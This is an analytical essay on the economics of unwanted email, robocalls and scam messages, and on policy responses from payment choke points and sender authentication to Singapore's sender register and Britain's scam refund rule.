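Spammers could easily replace most of what they used. Infected computers cost a few cents each, and a shop could move to a new web address if somebody shut down the old one. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues looked for a part of the business that was harder to replace. They traced nearly a billion links in spam and bought goods from the shops behind them. According to Tow, a handful of banks processed the payments for 95% of those goods.

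A shop needs an acquiring bank to accept card payments on its behalf. A follow-up study, *Priceless* (McCoy and colleagues, 2012), found only 30 acquiring banks serving these merchants over two years, according to the MIT notes. Changing banks was expensive and financially risky. This made their service a choke point, meaning one that many abusers need and few firms provide.

Card networks already penalized merchants if customers disputed more than about 1% of charges, which helps to explain why spam pharmacies generally shipped the pills. After *Click Trajectories* appeared, drug and software companies complained to Visa. Visa then classified all pharmaceutical sales as high-risk, which put the banks involved under stricter supervision. It also explicitly banned illegal drug sales and goods that infringed trademarks, so it could fine banks that handled them.

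Spammers can make up for filtering by sending more messages, but this doesn't help when they lose their bank. If a filter stops 80% of messages, sending five times as many gets the same number through. But when the shop cannot take payment, the conversion rate falls to nearly zero for every affiliate, and sending more messages only adds to the cost. Some affiliate programs began asking customers for photo identification, hoping to keep out researchers and investigators who were making test purchases, but this also put off real customers.

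It is hard to say how much pressure on payments reduced the total volume of spam, because companies and police were also shutting down botnets in those years. The method also has limits. The sales may have been legal in the bank's own country, and some customers had found the shops through ordinary web searches. Above all, it works only against businesses that take card payments, and not against phishers, who steal passwords and do not need a merchant account. Levine (2026) observes in *History of the Economics of the Internet?* that spam is now mixed with phishing and malicious software.

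### Proving where an email came from

Email originally let senders write any address they liked in the "From" line. Three checks now make this much harder.

Under Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the domain in the message's return address, which readers rarely see, and checks whether the sending server is on the list.

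DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) lets a receiving server confirm that a domain signed a message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts. The sending server signs the message with a secret key, and the receiving server checks the signature with a matching public key that the domain publishes.

A forger could still pass both SPF and DKIM with his own domain while showing a bank's address in the "From" line. The third check, DMARC, requires the domain in that line to match one that passed either check. The domain's owner can also publish instructions to reject messages that fail, treat them as suspicious or take no action.

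These checks existed for years before most senders had to use them. Google announced rules for bulk senders in Kumaran (2023), *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Since February 2024, anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts has had to set up all three. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* adds that marketing emails need a one-click way to unsubscribe. Senders should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3% (15 complaints per 5,000 messages). In November 2025, Gmail began rejecting more of the mail that breaks the rules.

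Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's results, as reported by Forbes. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024. If both figures cover the same period, unauthenticated messages fell from about 410 billion to about 140 billion. Kumaran reports that an earlier, looser requirement had already cut unauthenticated mail by 75%.

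The results show that a provider of Gmail's size can change how bulk senders worldwide behave, but they do not show that spam fell by as much. The number of unauthenticated messages drops when a forger gives up, when an honest company fixes its settings, or when a spammer starts to authenticate. The drop was about 720 million messages a day, which is small compared with the nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day that Gmail was already blocking in 2023. Valimail, which sells authentication services, notes that most email marketers told receiving servers to take no action when a message fails the DMARC check. Gmail's rules allow this setting, but it does little to stop forgers.

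Spammers can also authenticate domains that they own. In the Google paper that Metro summarizes, about 40% of spam could already pass some form of sender check in the mid-2000s. Authentication helps mainly by making forgery harder, so that complaints count against the domain that sent the mail rather than an innocent company whose name a spammer forged. A spammer whose domain draws many complaints then has to abandon it and buy another.

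A spammer's spending on domains depends on how many messages each one can send before it is blocked. Tow found new domains on sale for $1.28 to $2.69. If a provider blocks each domain after 5,000 messages, a spammer needs 200 of them to send a million messages, at a cost of roughly $260 to $540. If each domain lasts for a million messages, the spammer needs only one. Tow argues that such cheap domains cause identity-based defenses to fail, but that is true only if providers are slow to block them. A large provider can raise a spammer's costs substantially by spotting a bad domain within a few thousand messages, but somebody running a single mail server cannot.

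### AI-written spam in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed account of AI-written bulk email comes from Tow's own mailbox. For ten and a half months from June 2025, he received a median of 7 spam messages a day. In mid-April 2026 the number jumped to more than 290 on weekdays and stayed there. From then until the end of May, he collected 12,078 messages with 6,308 different subject lines from 3,742 domains. About three-quarters of the domains sent him mail for less than a day.

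Nearly half of the messages, 5,824, contained text hidden from the reader, typically about 177 words of friendly chatter on topics such as moving a meeting to an earlier time. By Tow's measure, 98% of these passages were coherent English. Some messages accidentally included the instructions given to the AI system that wrote them. The instructions required new wording every time, in a natural first-person style, with no mention of money.

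The hidden text was meant to fool word-counting filters. By Graham's calculation, two words strongly associated with legitimate mail were enough to get obvious spam through. By 2004, spammers had tried adding random words. Coherent prose is harder to tell from real mail, and a language model can write a new passage for every message. Such text has less effect on a filter trained on one person's mail, because the spammer doesn't know which words that person's friends use. Filters can also look for hidden text, which is suspicious in itself.

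Tow took his sample from his spam folder, so most of these messages had failed to reach his inbox. The sample shows what spammers were trying, but not how often they succeeded. The sudden increase may also have been local. Microsoft counted about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, and Tow notes that the monthly total fell from 2.9 billion to 2.6 billion during the quarter. Microsoft mainly sees attacks on businesses, while Tow mostly received consumer offers, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, Microsoft's figures show no sign of a worldwide surge.

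This is roughly what the economics would predict, since spammers already spent very little on sending and rewording messages, and AI could not save them much. Many of the messages Tow received advertised insurance or debt relief and tried to collect contact details, which somebody could sell to other businesses. Pressure on payments is also less effective against this kind of spam, because the recipient does not buy anything from the spammer.

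Tow has stopped blocking individual domains. He runs his own AI model to read each message and recognize the offer, which changes much less often than the wording, and he says this mostly works. Graham took a similar approach in 2002, arguing that spammers could disguise everything except their sales pitch. Both approaches depend on the pitch being in the email. A sender who can hold a conversation can leave it out of the first message and just try to get a reply.

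## Internet telephony and robocalls, 2003–2026

Email cost senders almost nothing from the start, but prices and gatekeepers kept junk telephone calls scarce for most of the twentieth century. Levine explains that the caller's phone company paid the recipient's company for each call or each minute, a system called reciprocal compensation. Firms also needed expensive business lines to make many calls. There were few phone companies, because it was hard to connect to the signaling system that sets up calls between networks. The companies all knew one another, at least well enough to send payments.

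Dial-up internet access ended most of the payments. New phone companies installed the banks of modems that online services needed, and the older companies had to pay them when their own customers went online. The older companies had been happy to receive such payments, but now argued for abolishing them. Today almost every American phone company delivers calls from other companies for free, except in a few rural areas where service is costly.

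Voice over internet protocol (VoIP), which carries calls as data over the internet, removed the other two barriers. A single computer could place calls that had once required many business lines, and Levine says that joining the phone network became no harder than connecting to an internet provider. This let in "sleazy anonymous telcos" that carried junk calls. VoIP also removed the barrier of distance. According to the opening remarks at a Senate Aging Committee hearing (2017), mass calling had once been difficult and expensive, particularly across borders, and older equipment could not easily disguise the caller's number. With VoIP, an overseas call center could reach American homes at almost no cost and display any number, including one from the victim's own town.

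### What a robocall costs and earns

When the FTC sent warning letters to VoIP providers in 2020, its consumer protection director, Andrew Smith, said such companies let fraudsters call people for "a fraction of a penny per minute" (Sophos, *How many illegal robocalls do you get?*). At half a cent a minute, a 30-second recording would cost a quarter of a cent and a five-minute conversation would cost 2.5 cents, excluding wages. A million answered recordings would cost $2,500, which is 50 times the price of a million emails ($50) but a hundredth of the price of a million of the cheapest advertising letters.

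Phone scams bring in far more per contact than spam did. Americans received about 29.6 billion scam robocalls and texts in 2025 and lost nearly $2 billion to them, according to *Attorney General Formella Pushes Federal Government to Further Crackdown on Illegal Robocalls* (New Hampshire Attorney General's Office, 2026). That is just under 7 cents per call or text, while Storm's pharmacy emails brought in less than a thousandth of a cent each. The comparison is rough because it mixes calls with texts and many victims never report their losses.

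People who lost money to scam calls in the first half of 2026 lost $3,973 on average, according to Detroit Free Press figures in WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026). That amount would pay for about 1.6 million answered recordings. Scammers usually spend more on staff to talk to the people who respond than on the recordings. Many recordings ask listeners to press a key so that staff speak only to those who have shown some interest.

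Phone companies also have less reason to stop junk calls than email providers have to stop spam. Spam costs an email provider money, but the National Consumer Law Center's *Scam Robocalls* (2022) says that every answered scam call earns money for each company along its route. The company that delivers the call can rarely charge the others for doing so, but companies in the middle still charge for passing it along. The center, a consumer advocacy group, mainly blames small "pop-up" VoIP providers, some of which had received repeated warnings. At half a cent a minute, such a provider would take in $25,000 from ten million answered recordings averaging 30 seconds each, so it has a reason not to ask its customers many questions.

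### Why the Do Not Call Registry stopped only lawful callers

American lawmakers first treated unwanted calls as a marketing problem. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 regulates robocalls, which the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Consumers and Businesses from Fraudulent Robocalls* (2018) defines as calls that use an automatic dialer to deliver a recorded message. In 2003 the FTC opened the National Do Not Call Registry, a list of numbers telemarketers must not call. It held about 258.5 million numbers by late 2025, according to Orrick's *FTC releases its 2025 National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025).

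Legitimate companies had good reason to obey the rules, since each violation carried a penalty of up to $40,000, according to testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee. The FTC also banned most recorded sales calls in 2008, as VoIP was making them cheap. The ban exempts political, survey and purely informational calls, and it lets charities send recordings to their members and past donors.

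Robocall complaints kept rising anyway. The FTC (2017) told the Senate that it received more than 3.4 million in 2016 and more than 3.5 million in the first eight months of 2017, so the monthly rate rose by about half. Unlike a company that sells windows under its own name, a swindler abroad who displays a false number has no assets or reputation to lose. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Warns of Rising Robocall Threat Driven by AI, Foreign Scammers* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who said that many foreign callers "don't bat an eye" at the risk of civil enforcement. The registry probably removed many lawful sales calls, which made the remaining calls more likely to be fraudulent.

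### How phone companies sign calls

At the end of 2019, Congress passed the TRACED Act (Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence), which required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make phone companies authenticate caller ID. The FCC has enforced this requirement since June 30, 2021, though it gave some companies more time. The authentication system is called STIR/SHAKEN, after the acronyms of its two technical standards, and it resembles the digital signatures that mail servers attach to email.

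According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), the company that puts a call onto an internet-based network creates a digital token. The token contains the caller's number, the company's name and signature, and a grade, called an attestation, for how much the company knows about the caller.

| Attestation | What the signing company asserts |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, and the customer has the right to use the number |
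| B | It knows the customer but cannot confirm the right to use the number |
| C | It is only passing on a call from elsewhere, such as another country, and can confirm neither |

The token travels with the call. The recipient's phone company checks the signature with the signer's public key, as a mail server would. The company can then use the result to help decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

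To sign calls, a company needs a certificate from one of 11 approved authorities, and a governing body sets the conditions for getting and keeping that certificate. The company may hire another firm to do the technical work of signing, but it must choose the attestation level itself and use its own certificate, which makes it answerable for a false attestation.

An A therefore records a phone company's claim about its customer. As with email domains, a criminal can get a correct A by renting a number, and a careless or dishonest company can give an A to anybody.

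### Lost signatures and signed robocalls

The token can travel only over internet-based networks, so a call loses its signature if it crosses older switching equipment anywhere on its route. TNS (2026), which sells call-analysis services to phone companies, found that 85% of traffic between the seven largest American carriers carried a valid signature in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. Even calls that started on VoIP often lost their signatures, and only 35% of the largest carriers' VoIP calls passed the check.

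The largest carriers' progress has stalled. They had already reached 85% in 2023, according to TNS (2024), and were still at about 85% in the first half of 2026, when smaller companies were at around 20% (TNS, 2026). TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) found that only 44.5% of calls still had a signature when they reached the networks of its customers, who buy its call-signing and robocall-prevention software. That was up from an 18-month low of 38.0% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025).

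Engineers have proposed ways around the old equipment. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) develops the idea of sending the token separately over the internet, where the recipient's phone company can collect it when the call arrives. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) proposes replacing signatures with a challenge, sent by the receiving side, that only someone who controls the displayed number can answer. The FCC told companies with older networks to upgrade or work on an alternative, but *Spoofing Against Spoofing* notes that the FCC had not specified what the alternative should be.

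Robocallers also learned to get their calls signed. In TNS's data for early 2026, 17% of calls confirmed to have a false number carried an A-level attestation. TransNexus found an A on 28.4% of all calls that reached its customers. If the two samples were comparable, a call with an A would be only about 40% less likely than the average call to have a false number. TNS also reports that, of the calls that passed verification, software flagged 10–12% as unwanted.

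TransNexus ranked companies by the share of their signed calls that were robocalls. The ten with the highest shares gave the top attestation grade, an A, to 83.7% of the calls they signed, compared with about two-thirds among all signed calls. The attestation is therefore of little use unless the recipient's phone company also considers who gave it. TransNexus recommends scoring each signer by its record, much as Gmail scores the domains that send mail.

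### Making carriers answer for the calls they admit

Signatures also help investigators find where a call entered the network, a process called traceback. An industry group asks the company that delivered a suspicious call which company passed it on, then asks that company the same question, and continues until it reaches the source. Each company must answer within 24 hours. Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCC ordered American networks to stop accepting calls from eight companies that had ignored several requests.

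The FCC can cut a phone company off from American phones by removing it from the Robocall Mitigation Database, because other companies may accept calls only from those listed. Phone companies must register there, certify whether they sign calls, and explain how they keep illegal ones off their networks. FCC rules also require them to know their customers, check the companies that send them traffic, and block some kinds of illegal calls.

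Enforcing these rules is a large job. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025) counted 9,242 companies in the database, far more than Levine's small circle of phone companies that all knew one another. Only 44% had fully complied, down from 47% in 2024. By October 2026, the figure was 42%, according to a Colorado PIRG Foundation news release carried by Targeted News Service. These are percentages of companies rather than calls, so a tiny provider counts as much as Verizon, but they show that robocallers have many poorly defended ways into the phone network.

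Murray and colleagues, who work for a consumer advocacy group, also report that the FCC shut down 1,400 violators in 2025. A shutdown would be a heavy penalty for an established company, but a pop-up provider may have to do little more than register under a new name, much as spammers abandon one web domain and buy another.

In August 2025, state attorneys general also sent warning letters to 37 providers, demanding that they stop carrying illegal robocalls, according to The Independent. The California Attorney General's Office later named four companies that were still transmitting millions of suspected illegal calls despite earlier notices.

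The FCC's proposals of May 2026 would put more of the burden on companies that accept calls from other companies. Under the main proposals, listed in *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026), a company would have to collect and verify information about each provider that sends it traffic, monitor the calls, and refuse service if the provider may be a source of illegal ones. The rules would explicitly forbid false attestations and prohibit routing calls over old equipment to strip their signatures. Companies in the middle of a route would have to sign any unsigned calls they received, and unauthenticated calls would face blocking.

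It makes sense to put pressure on the bigger companies that carry calls for small providers, because a robocaller can change providers easily but each new provider still needs one of those companies. If a bigger company risks a penalty for the calls it lets in, it has a reason to demand references, deposits or a gradual start from new providers. Some honest small providers will probably struggle to connect as a result, and blocking unsigned calls could cut off people served by older networks.

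A related proposal would require phone companies to collect a name, physical address, government identification number and second phone number from every new or renewing customer. Bode (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, reports that 16 groups object on privacy grounds because the rule would largely end anonymous prepaid phones. He also argues that the government already fails to collect fines or hold large companies accountable. That criticism applies to any liability rule, since uncollected penalties do not change a company's financial incentives.

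### How many robocalls remain

YouMail, which sells a call-blocking app, publishes the most widely used estimates of robocall volume. Americans received about 50 to 55 billion robocalls each year from 2021 to 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. The total was 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025. It then fell modestly to 48.7 billion in the twelve months to June 2026, although June was the busiest month since July 2025, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026).

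Those totals include reminders from pharmacies and schools. An early edition of U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Ringing in Our Fears* reported that scam robocalls had fallen by about 47% since the previous June, as companies were installing the new technology. But unwanted calls, meaning scams and telemarketing, later rose from 2.14 billion a month in 2024 to 2.56 billion in 2025, according to The Independent, while the total number of robocalls hardly changed. In October 2026 the Colorado PIRG Foundation put unwanted calls at more than 2.1 billion a month, about the same as in 2024.

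The trend in complaints to the FTC is more favorable. Orrick reports that complaints rose in fiscal 2025 but were still about half their 2021 level. Phone companies may be blocking or labeling more of the calls before anyone answers. People may also have stopped answering calls from strangers or given up complaining.

Authentication has probably changed how scammers call more than how often they call. The New Hampshire Attorney General's Office says scammers can no longer easily display somebody else's number and now need access to real ones. The office has joined other states in asking the FCC to restrict that access. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted on November 19, 2026, to bar several Chinese telecom companies from getting American numbers directly. Having to obtain real numbers raises scammers' costs and leaves records for investigators. Scammers must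 also pay to replace each blocked number, as spammers do with blocked domains.

*Robocalls* (2026) gives two reasons why signing has not reduced the volume of calls. Signing cannot fully authenticate calls from abroad or calls that cross older circuits, and robocallers have adapted to both gaps. A third reason is that a phone company earns money from an answered scam call whether the attestation is true or false, so honest signing depends on the risk of a fine or of losing access to the network.

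The recent decline may be partly due to that risk, since it followed the removals and warnings of 2025. The timing is weak evidence, because scammers were also moving to text messages. Robocalls to New Hampshire's area code fell by about 17% in the first part of 2026, compared with the 13% decline that YouMail reports nationally.

### The cloned voice of President Biden

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters in the state got a recorded call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It urged Democrats to stay home and save their vote for November, although people who voted in the primary could also vote in November. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. The state's attorney general estimated the number of calls at between 5,000 and 25,000.

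Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, admitted arranging them. He said he had acted on his own to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Paul Carpenter, a magician, said Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software. Kramer put the cost of the whole operation at about $500, which works out to between 2 and 10 cents a call.

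AI made the imitation cheap, but the calls were otherwise ordinary robocalls with a false number. Investigators traced them in about two weeks to Life Corporation, a Texas company, and to Lingo Telecom, which had put them on the network. Lingo had signed the calls with an A, the system's highest grade, even though the caller had no right to use Sullivan's number. Although the grade was wrong, the signature identified the company responsible.

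The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for the false caller ID. Lingo had agreed the month before to pay $1 million and to check its customers and attestations more carefully. Even if Lingo carried all 25,000 calls, its payment comes to $40 a call, thousands of times what a phone company would normally earn from one. But few robocalls attract so much attention from investigators, so a careless company can expect a far lower penalty on average.

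New Hampshire prosecutors were less successful. They charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. He had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved its date. Nobody established how many people stayed home because of the call. Biden won the primary easily on write-in votes.

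On February 8, 2024, less than three weeks after the call, the FCC ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the 1991 telephone law. Callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to use one. This requirement covers political calls to mobile phones, although the FTC's robocall rule exempts political calls. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate, a right that recipients of illegal email lack.

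In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial courts in civil enforcement cases do not have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 law. A judge could therefore reject the FCC's ruling and read "artificial" differently, although the FCC's reading follows the ordinary meaning of the word. The ruling should cover an AI that holds a conversation by phone as well as one that reads out a script, but it does not cover a chatbot that argues for a candidate in writing, because the chatbot does not use a voice.

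## Text messages, chat apps and who pays for scam losses, 2016–2026

A text shows the scammer's opening line even to people who would ignore a ringing phone. Texts have never been as cheap as email, because phone companies usually charge for sending them in bulk. A SIM farm, a bank of many SIM cards run from one computer, avoids the charge by using consumer plans with unlimited texts. If a $10 card sends 5,000 texts before the phone company blocks it, a million texts cost $2,000, a little less than a million 30-second robocalls. The same cards can receive the codes that apps send to verify new accounts.

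Companies can also send texts under a name instead of a number. For years, many phone networks did not check whether senders were entitled to the names they used. Because phones group texts by the name displayed, a forged message could appear in the same thread as a bank's real ones. In December 2021, scammers used this trick on customers of OCBC, a bank in Singapore. About 790 people lost S$13.7 million, an average of about S$17,000 each.

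Chat apps removed even the price of a text. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message. The company therefore can't filter messages by their wording, as email providers can. It has to rely on user reports and look for suspicious behavior, such as a new account writing to hundreds of strangers. In 2019 WhatsApp said it was banning about two million accounts a month.

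Faster bank transfers made it easier for scammers to collect money. Spam pharmacies had needed a bank that would accept card payments for them, and card networks could reverse a charge. Britain's Faster Payments system, which opened in 2008, moves money between accounts within seconds, and the sender cannot cancel the payment. In authorized push payment (APP) fraud, a scammer persuades the victim to make such a transfer. Passwords and security codes don't prevent this, because the real customer is making the payment. The money often goes to a "mule", someone who lets criminals use their account, and it may be gone before the victim suspects anything.

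These frauds bring in far more per victim than a $98 order of pills. The average investment scam cost British victims about £14,900 in 2025, according to figures in the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which UK Finance, the banks' trade association, compiles from its members. A scammer who expects that much money can afford to spend weeks talking to a victim, and criminal groups run compounds of workers to hold these conversations.

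### Singapore's register of sender names

Singapore's telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), began testing a register of sender names in August 2021 and opened the full register in March 2022, after a surge in text scams. A bank could register its name, and the phone networks would block texts from anyone else who used it. More than 120 organizations had joined by August 2022 (IMDA, 2022), but scammers could still use any unregistered name.

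Registration therefore became compulsory on January 31, 2023, for every organization that wanted to send texts under a name. Applicants need a Singapore business number, even if they are based abroad. Texts from unregistered names then arrived under the label "Likely-SCAM". IMDA planned to block them after about six months, according to Global Compliance News (2022). The number of registered organizations grew from 198 in October 2022 to nearly 4,000 by December 2023.

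Text scams fell sharply at both stages. IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* reports a 64% drop between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, and IMDA later reported a 70% drop in the three months after registration became compulsory. The first figure probably overstates the register's effect, since it starts from the quarter of the OCBC scam, when cases were unusually high. The second covers only three months. Phone companies had also begun scanning texts for scams in 2022, so the register may not account for the whole decline.

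Even so, the drop did little to reduce Singapore's total, because texts accounted for only about 8% of scam reports by the second quarter of 2022. Police counted 31,728 scams in 2022 and 46,563 in 2023, the year that registration became compulsory. Most of the growth was in scams that had never depended on texts. Some text scammers surely switched channels, but 8% of the 2022 total is about 2,500 cases, so even if all of them had switched, that would explain only about a sixth of the increase.

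The register does not apply to texts sent from ordinary mobile numbers, as Commsrisk, a telecoms news site, points out, so a SIM farm can still send scam texts. It also does not cover messages sent over the internet. iMessage and Google Messages display these alongside ordinary texts, so in November 2025 the government ordered Apple and Google to stop accounts on those services from posing as government agencies.

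Singapore had a similar experience with calls. In the first nine months of 2022, about 700 million calls from abroad displayed a Singapore number. Phone companies began blocking those with forged numbers that December, and a year later the figure had fallen by 97%, to 18 million. Meanwhile, the number of blocked international calls doubled to more than 300 million, nearly all of them displaying foreign numbers. The companies may have become better at catching such calls, or callers may have stopped forging local numbers.

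Scam cases in Singapore fell from 51,501 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). Losses fell less, by 17.9% to S$913.1 million, so the average loss per case rose by about 13%, to roughly S$24,500. Cases in which scammers impersonated government officials more than doubled.

### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

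WhatsApp's best-known restriction concerned rumors rather than fraud. In 2018, after false stories about kidnappers led mobs in India to kill several people, the company cut the number of chats to which a user could forward a message at once from about 250 to five in India and 20 elsewhere. It extended the limit of five to all countries in January 2019. In April 2020 it limited messages that had already passed through a chain of at least five forwards to one chat at a time. The app counts the forwards, so nobody at the company has to read the message.

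Later that month WhatsApp said highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70%. That is a large effect for a small inconvenience, since a determined user can still forward a message repeatedly or copy its text into a new one. But the figure is the company's own count over a few weeks. It leaves out copied texts and doesn't measure how many people eventually saw a given rumor.

A forwarding limit stops a rumor only if it cuts the average number of new people each recipient passes it to below one. Otherwise, it only delays the rumor. At an average of three, a rumor needs 13 rounds of forwarding before a single round reaches a million people. Halving the average to 1.5 raises that to 35 rounds but doesn't stop the spread. At 0.9, the rumor dies out after reaching about ten people in all.

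*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), by Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues, tested the five-chat limit with a model of how diseases spread, using data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The limit delayed messages considerably but did not stop the most contagious ones. The study came before the stricter limit of 2020, which may have done more. Delay can still help if it gives fact-checkers time to respond or keeps an election rumor from spreading widely before the vote.

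Slowing the spread of false rumors may still have little effect on what people believe. Before Brazil's 2022 election, Tiago Ventura and colleagues paid some WhatsApp users to stop opening the photos, videos and audio they received. These users remembered seeing fewer false rumors, but the experiment found little effect on their beliefs.

Forwarding limits hardly affect a scammer who writes to each victim separately, because someone hoping to make thousands of pounds will put up with a few extra taps. The limits work when recipients spread the message, because those taps are enough to put off people who gain nothing by forwarding it.

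### Why make the banks pay?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. That party will then compare the cost of prevention with the cost of the accident and choose the smaller.

Suppose a fake investment advert will take £10,000 from its victims. The platform that carries it could catch it for £100, and the banks could stop the transfers for £1,000. Customers could protect themselves only by spending £3,000 worth of time checking every offer. Making the platform pay for the loss therefore prevents it at the lowest cost. Making the banks pay costs £900 more, but that is still £2,000 less than leaving the job to customers. The banks could pay the platform to do the checking, but every bank would benefit from fewer scams on the platform, so each would prefer to let another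 one pay.

Since October 7, 2024, British law has required banks and other payment companies to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, usually within five business days. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Refunds are capped at £85,000 per claim, and the sending bank may deduct up to £100. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after banks objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The lower limit still covers more than 99% of eligible claims. A bank can refuse to refund customers who were especially careless, unless they were vulnerable in a way that made it harder to protect themselves.

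The biggest change was for the receiving bank, which can now expect to pay up to £10,000 if a mule with an account there receives £20,000 from victims. Previously, the victim's own bank paid any refund, so a bank that held a mule's account had little financial reason to look for it. Banks that had signed an earlier voluntary code refunded 68% of what their customers lost in 2023, while most others refunded far less.

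Splitting scam losses between the sending and receiving banks weakens each bank's incentive to prevent them. A bank that could prevent a £1,000 loss by spending £600 would save only £500. But making one bank bear the whole loss would leave the other with no reason to act, and both have useful information. The sending bank knows how its customer normally behaves, and the receiving bank can see money moving quickly in and out of a new account.

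### Did fraud fall?

UK Finance's figures show APP fraud rising after the rule took effect, though the result depends on how one counts. The figures for 2026 come from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

| Period | Cases | Losses | Share returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 195,996 | £583.2m | 44% |
| 2023 | 232,427 | £459.7m | 62% |
| 2024 | 231,474 | £484.0m | 56% |
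| 2025 | 248,070 | £576.4m | 61% |
| First half of 2026 | 138,345 | £316m | 65% |

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, found the opposite. In the rule's first year, the value of scams sent through Faster Payments was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell by less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700.

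The two disagree mainly because Frontier counted each scam on the day the victim paid, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim. This matters a great deal for investment scams, which victims may take 18 months on average to report. Many of the claims in UK Finance's 2025 figures therefore concern payments made before the rule existed. To compare like with like, Frontier counted only scams that victims reported within six months. UK Finance (2026) objected when the evaluation appeared that this leaves out many of the longest and most expensive frauds.

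Frontier's best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the companies with the worst rates improved most. The five that had received the most stolen money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut it by at most 23%, and some not at all. Companies with unusually bad figures tend to improve somewhat anyway, but probably not by that much. Several companies also told Frontier that they had invested because of the prospect of paying refunds. The chief executive of one led a review that introduced new detection software and holds on risky payments.

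The later figures are less encouraging. PYMNTS's *Authorized Push Payment Fraud Losses in UK Rise 12%* gives losses of £257.5 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves about £319 million of the year's total for the second half. Losses therefore jumped in mid-2025 and then stayed level. Slow reporting explains only part of the increase. Purchase scams, in which a buyer pays for goods that never arrive, usually come to light quickly, yet banks recorded about 95,000 of them in the first half of 2026, up from an average of 88,000 per half-year in 2025.

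The rule probably reduced the fraud it covers in its first year, but the total has kept growing. UK Finance presents evidence that the total might have grown faster without the rule. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, recorded a 62% rise in attempted scams at nine British institutions in 2025.

### Where the fraud went

The refund rule does not cover payments to foreign accounts or cryptocurrency exchanges, and fraud through both increased. Frontier estimates that consumers' losses through international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. If the rule caused all of that increase, displacement canceled out a little over half of the £73 million fall. Scam payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began in 2023, and Frontier's total already includes many of those payments, so subtracting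 them again would count them twice. Which?, a consumer organization, also reports a sharp rise in scams that use transfers within the same bank, which the rule also excludes.

Counting displaced fraud changes the result from a clear success to roughly breaking even. Frontier puts the industry's extra costs at £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for fraud prevention. Subtracting these from the £73 million fall leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Adding £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported, and deducting the £39 million rise in international fraud, gives a result between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the benefits exceed the costs, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

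A slower shift in the type of scam had started years earlier. In 2021 British banks recorded 29,406 cases of criminals posing as the police or the victim's bank, with losses of £137.3 million. By 2025 cases had fallen by 80% and losses by 60%. Losses to purchase scams rose by 84% over the same four years. Losses to investment scams fell until 2023, then more than doubled by 2025.

Banks have better tools against impersonation. A bank can check whether the payee name a customer enters matches the account, and warn customers that no real bank asks people to move their money to a "safe account". These checks do little against a fake investment company that takes payments under its own name. As with signed emails and calls, a criminal can pass the check by no longer pretending to be somebody else, but he then has to win the victim's trust himself, which usually takes more conversation. Victims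 of romance scams make nearly ten payments on average.

### Careless customers and blocked payments

Banks warned before the rule began that guaranteed refunds would make people careless and encourage false claims. So far there is little sign of either. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks rejected 3% of claims in the first 18 months because the customer had not taken enough care. Frontier found that they rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as attempts to cheat. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that refunded victims said they felt more vigilant afterward, in a survey of more than 1,500 adults that the regulator published.

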